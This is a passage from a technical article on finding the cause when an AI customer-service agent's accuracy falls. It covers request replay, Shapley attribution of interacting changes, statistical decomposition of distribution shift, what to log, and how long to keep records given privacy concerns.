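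To check for an update, the shop can replay several hundred requests with only the language model live. The model then receives the same inputs as before, so any drop in accuracy beyond normal variation must come from the model or how its provider runs it. The replay results, not the original answers, are the right baseline for testing the index and the tools.

An unchanged agent's results can vary a lot between runs. Shah notes that hosted models can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, partly because the arithmetic depends on how the provider groups requests. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DAAF*, ran an agent on 114 tasks from a simulated telecoms help desk, and it failed 83. When they reran the unchanged agent three times, it solved an average of 12% of the tasks it had failed. Overall success rose only from 27% to 29%, which implies that the agent failed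 about a quarter of the tasks it had previously solved. If the shop replayed only failures, almost any swap would seem to help, so it needs to replay successes too.

If the provider still offers the old model under a dated name, the shop can replay requests with both versions. Once the provider retires the old model, the shop can no longer test it with the new index.

### When two changes interact

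Suppose the shop has ruled out the tools and the language model, leaving the index and the users. It runs both samples of requests through both indexes and measures accuracy:

| | Old users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Old index | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| New index | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Changing only the index lowers the score by 0.04, and changing only the users lowers it by 0.06. Changing both lowers it by 0.16, which is 0.06 more than the sum of the separate drops. This extra drop could happen if the new index handles Spanish questions badly and the old users asked very few of them.

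The loss attributed to each change therefore depends on the order in which the shop introduces them:

| Order | Loss from the index | Loss from the users |
|---|---|---|
| Index first | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Users first | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The averages are called Shapley values, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, and they add up to the full 0.16. For n changes, let v(S) be the loss when only the changes in the set S are present. The Shapley value of change i is

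φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. With four changes there are 16 combinations, so testing each on 500 requests takes 8,000 runs. To save runs, an operator can average over a random sample of orders.

Restoring the old index would raise accuracy from 0.78 to 0.88, a gain of 0.10. The index change's Shapley value is only 0.07 because the method splits the shared 0.06 equally between the two changes. That split is a convention, so the Shapley value doesn't predict what a repair would achieve. To choose a repair, the shop should measure how much each one improves the current system.

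The shared loss is also hard to measure precisely. With 500 separate requests for each of the four figures, its margin of error is nearly 0.06, about as large as the loss itself. Using the same requests for both indexes usually narrows the margin.

Yuan and colleagues swapped five parts of their telecoms agent, such as a support procedure and a prompt instruction, on 220 other tasks and found that the parts often interacted. A swap changed the outcome 11% of the time when made alone and 31% when combined with others. Testing each part alone would have missed 456 of the 515 cases in which a part had some effect. Some of this may be chance, because the researchers ran each combination only twice. The swaps were also deliberate edits to the agent rather than changes in an outside service.

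Reading the logs is a poor substitute for replay. When Yuan and colleagues gave a language model the full record of each failed task and a list of the five parts, in 41% of cases it chose a part whose replacement would help. Random choice would have been right in 37% of cases. A predictor they trained on replay results was right in 81%.

### Estimating causes from two samples

Statisticians have developed ways to explain a change in accuracy from two samples of data, which can help when replay isn't possible. They designed these methods for conventional prediction models, so applying them to an agent takes some care.

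Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split an increase in errors into three parts. Let r_P(x) and r_Q(x) be the error rates on requests of type x before and after the change. P and Q are the old and new mixes of requests, and S is a shared mix that gives most weight to requests common in both:

R_Q − R_P = (E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + E_S[r_Q − r_P] + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q])

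The weight of x in the shared mix is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). With real data, the weights come from a classifier trained to tell old examples from new ones.

Suppose the shop starts selling in France as well as Spain:

| | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests before | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Share of requests after | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Errors before | 6% | 30% | Unknown |
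| Errors after | 8% | 32% | 50% |
| Weight in shared mix | 81% | 19% | 0% |

The overall error rate rises from 8.4% to 23.6%, an increase of 15.2 percentage points. Of these, 2.1 points come from a larger share of difficult requests that the tests already covered, 2.0 from worse answers to the same kinds of request, and 11.1 from requests that were rare or absent before. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the split between the 2.1 and 11.1 points, which both come from changes in the requests, is somewhat arbitrary.

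For an agent, the middle part combines the effects of the index, the tools, the language model and any change in the rules, so the shop would still need replays to separate them. The method also requires some overlap between the two samples, can compare only two samples at a time, and works only for measures that average over individual requests.

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) make a finer division. They describe the data as a chain of causes, such as age affecting a patient's vital signs, in which any link may have changed. They reweight the old data to estimate performance when only some links have changed, then use Shapley values to calculate each link's share of the change in performance.

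In one test, researchers trained a model on data from the American Midwest to predict deaths in intensive care, then used it on hospitals in the South. They had deliberately removed many older patients from the training data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding older patients back reduced the performance gap by 36.6%. Nobody knows how much of the increase in error came from each of the other differences between the regions.

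The method assumes that the operator knows the causal structure, has data on every variable in it, and can treat the links as changing independently. It also assumes that every value in the new data occurred in the old data, which would not hold for the French requests. Zhang and colleagues show that the same data can support different attributions depending on which variable causes which.

Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) estimates the contribution of individual variables without a known causal structure and gives confidence intervals, but its method has to assume what form a partial shift takes. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) combines reweighting with regression, so the estimate can still be right when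 part of the statistical model is wrong. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups for which the model's performance has fallen sharply, which an average over all the shop's customers could hide.

### What to log

Replay is possible only if the shop saved the necessary data before anything went wrong. A record of Maria's request might look like this:

```json
{
  "request": "The kettle from order 48213 has a cracked lid. Can I return it?",
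  "received": "2026-10-07T10:14:00Z",
  "language_model": "provider-model-2026-09-14",
  "sampling": { "temperature": 0 },
  "prompt_version": "31",
  "embedding_model": "gemini-embedding-2",
  "index_version": "2026-10-01",
  "search": {
    "query": "return period damaged item",
    "filters": { "region": "EU" },
    "passages": ["returns-damaged-2", "returns-general-1"]
  },
  "tool_call": {
    "name": "find_order",
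    "schema_hash": "9f3a71",
    "arguments": { "customer_email": "maria@example.com", "order_number": "48213" },
    "raw_response": { "order_ref": "48977", "item": "toaster", "delivered": "2026-09-30" }
  },
  "answer": "You can return it until 29 November."
}
```

The example lists two passages to save space, but the shop should record all ten. Passage identifiers are enough only if the shop also keeps the text of each version. The shop should record the raw tool response, before its own code shortens it.

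The shop should also keep the old index itself. For 3,000 passages, with 3,072 four-byte numbers per vector, the vectors take up about 37 megabytes. For a billion passages, they would take up about 12 terabytes, so a large company might keep the old index for only a few weeks.

### How long to keep the records

The records have to cover the period before the fault, and some faults go unnoticed for months. Bajaj collected 36 publicly reported incidents and classed 19 as silent, meaning no alert fired and people discovered the failure through an audit, a complaint or a manual review.

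| Failure class | Incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0% | 2 hours |
| Integration, such as an outdated index | 10 | 40% | 2 days |
| Safety and compliance, such as leaked data | 13 | 62% | 3 days |
| Model drift, such as a silent model update | 4 | 50% | 5 days |
| Evaluation, such as an unrepresentative test set | 5 | 100% | 30 days |

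A sixth class, operational failures such as missing alerts, contains only invented composite cases. The paper's summary describes these failures as always silent, but its tables list them as delayed.

The detection times are rough at best because Bajaj assigned the labels, most classes contain only a few cases, and incidents that reach courts or newspapers are unusually serious. The paper describes the collection as failures of language-model systems, but it draws on the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software from 1999. The classes are also too broad to identify which part changed, since "model drift" covers both unannounced model updates and changes in users' requests.

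In one case in the paper's table, an outdated index served old banking rules for 2,880 hours, or 120 days. It is unclear from the table whether the case is real or a composite, but such a delay is plausible. A team that deleted its records after 30 days would by then have none from before the fault.

Keeping everything for months is a privacy risk, because the records contain customers' names, messages and purchases. Chronicle removes sensitive values before it stores a record. Replays that use the recorded response still work, but a live order lookup won't find Maria if a placeholder has replaced her email address. Redaction can also remove evidence of a mistake, such as an amount the agent misread. ProxyDrift's descriptors reveal less about individual customers, but the shop can't replay them.

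As a compromise, the shop can delete most customer records after a few weeks and keep a small permanent set for each release. It can build this set from invented customers with realistic orders in a test database, so that both recorded and live replays work. It should add new cases as its customers change.
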